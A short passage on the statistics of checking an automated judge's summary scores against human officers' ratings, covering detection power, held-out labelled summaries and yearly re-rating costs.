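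Three months of these ratings narrow the margin of error on the average gap between judge and officers from 0.35 points to 0.2, so the council will detect a large shift quickly but need longer to detect a small one. When a new judge version comes out, the 50 labelled summaries allow a more precise comparison. If the differences between the two versions' scores on each summary have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the council has about an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2.

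With 50 labels, the council can't check the ranking nearly as well, because noise would hide a fall in ρ from 0.5 to 0.4. If the new version orders the summaries very differently, the council needs more labels to find out which version is right. It also has to keep these 50 out of any prompt tuning.

The yearly repeat tests whether the officers still score the same way. If they now score the same summaries half a point lower, their standard has probably changed, and refitting the judge to the old labels would return it to a standard they no longer use. They should agree on the new rule and rate the 50 summaries again, which would cost $500 with one officer or $1,500 with three.
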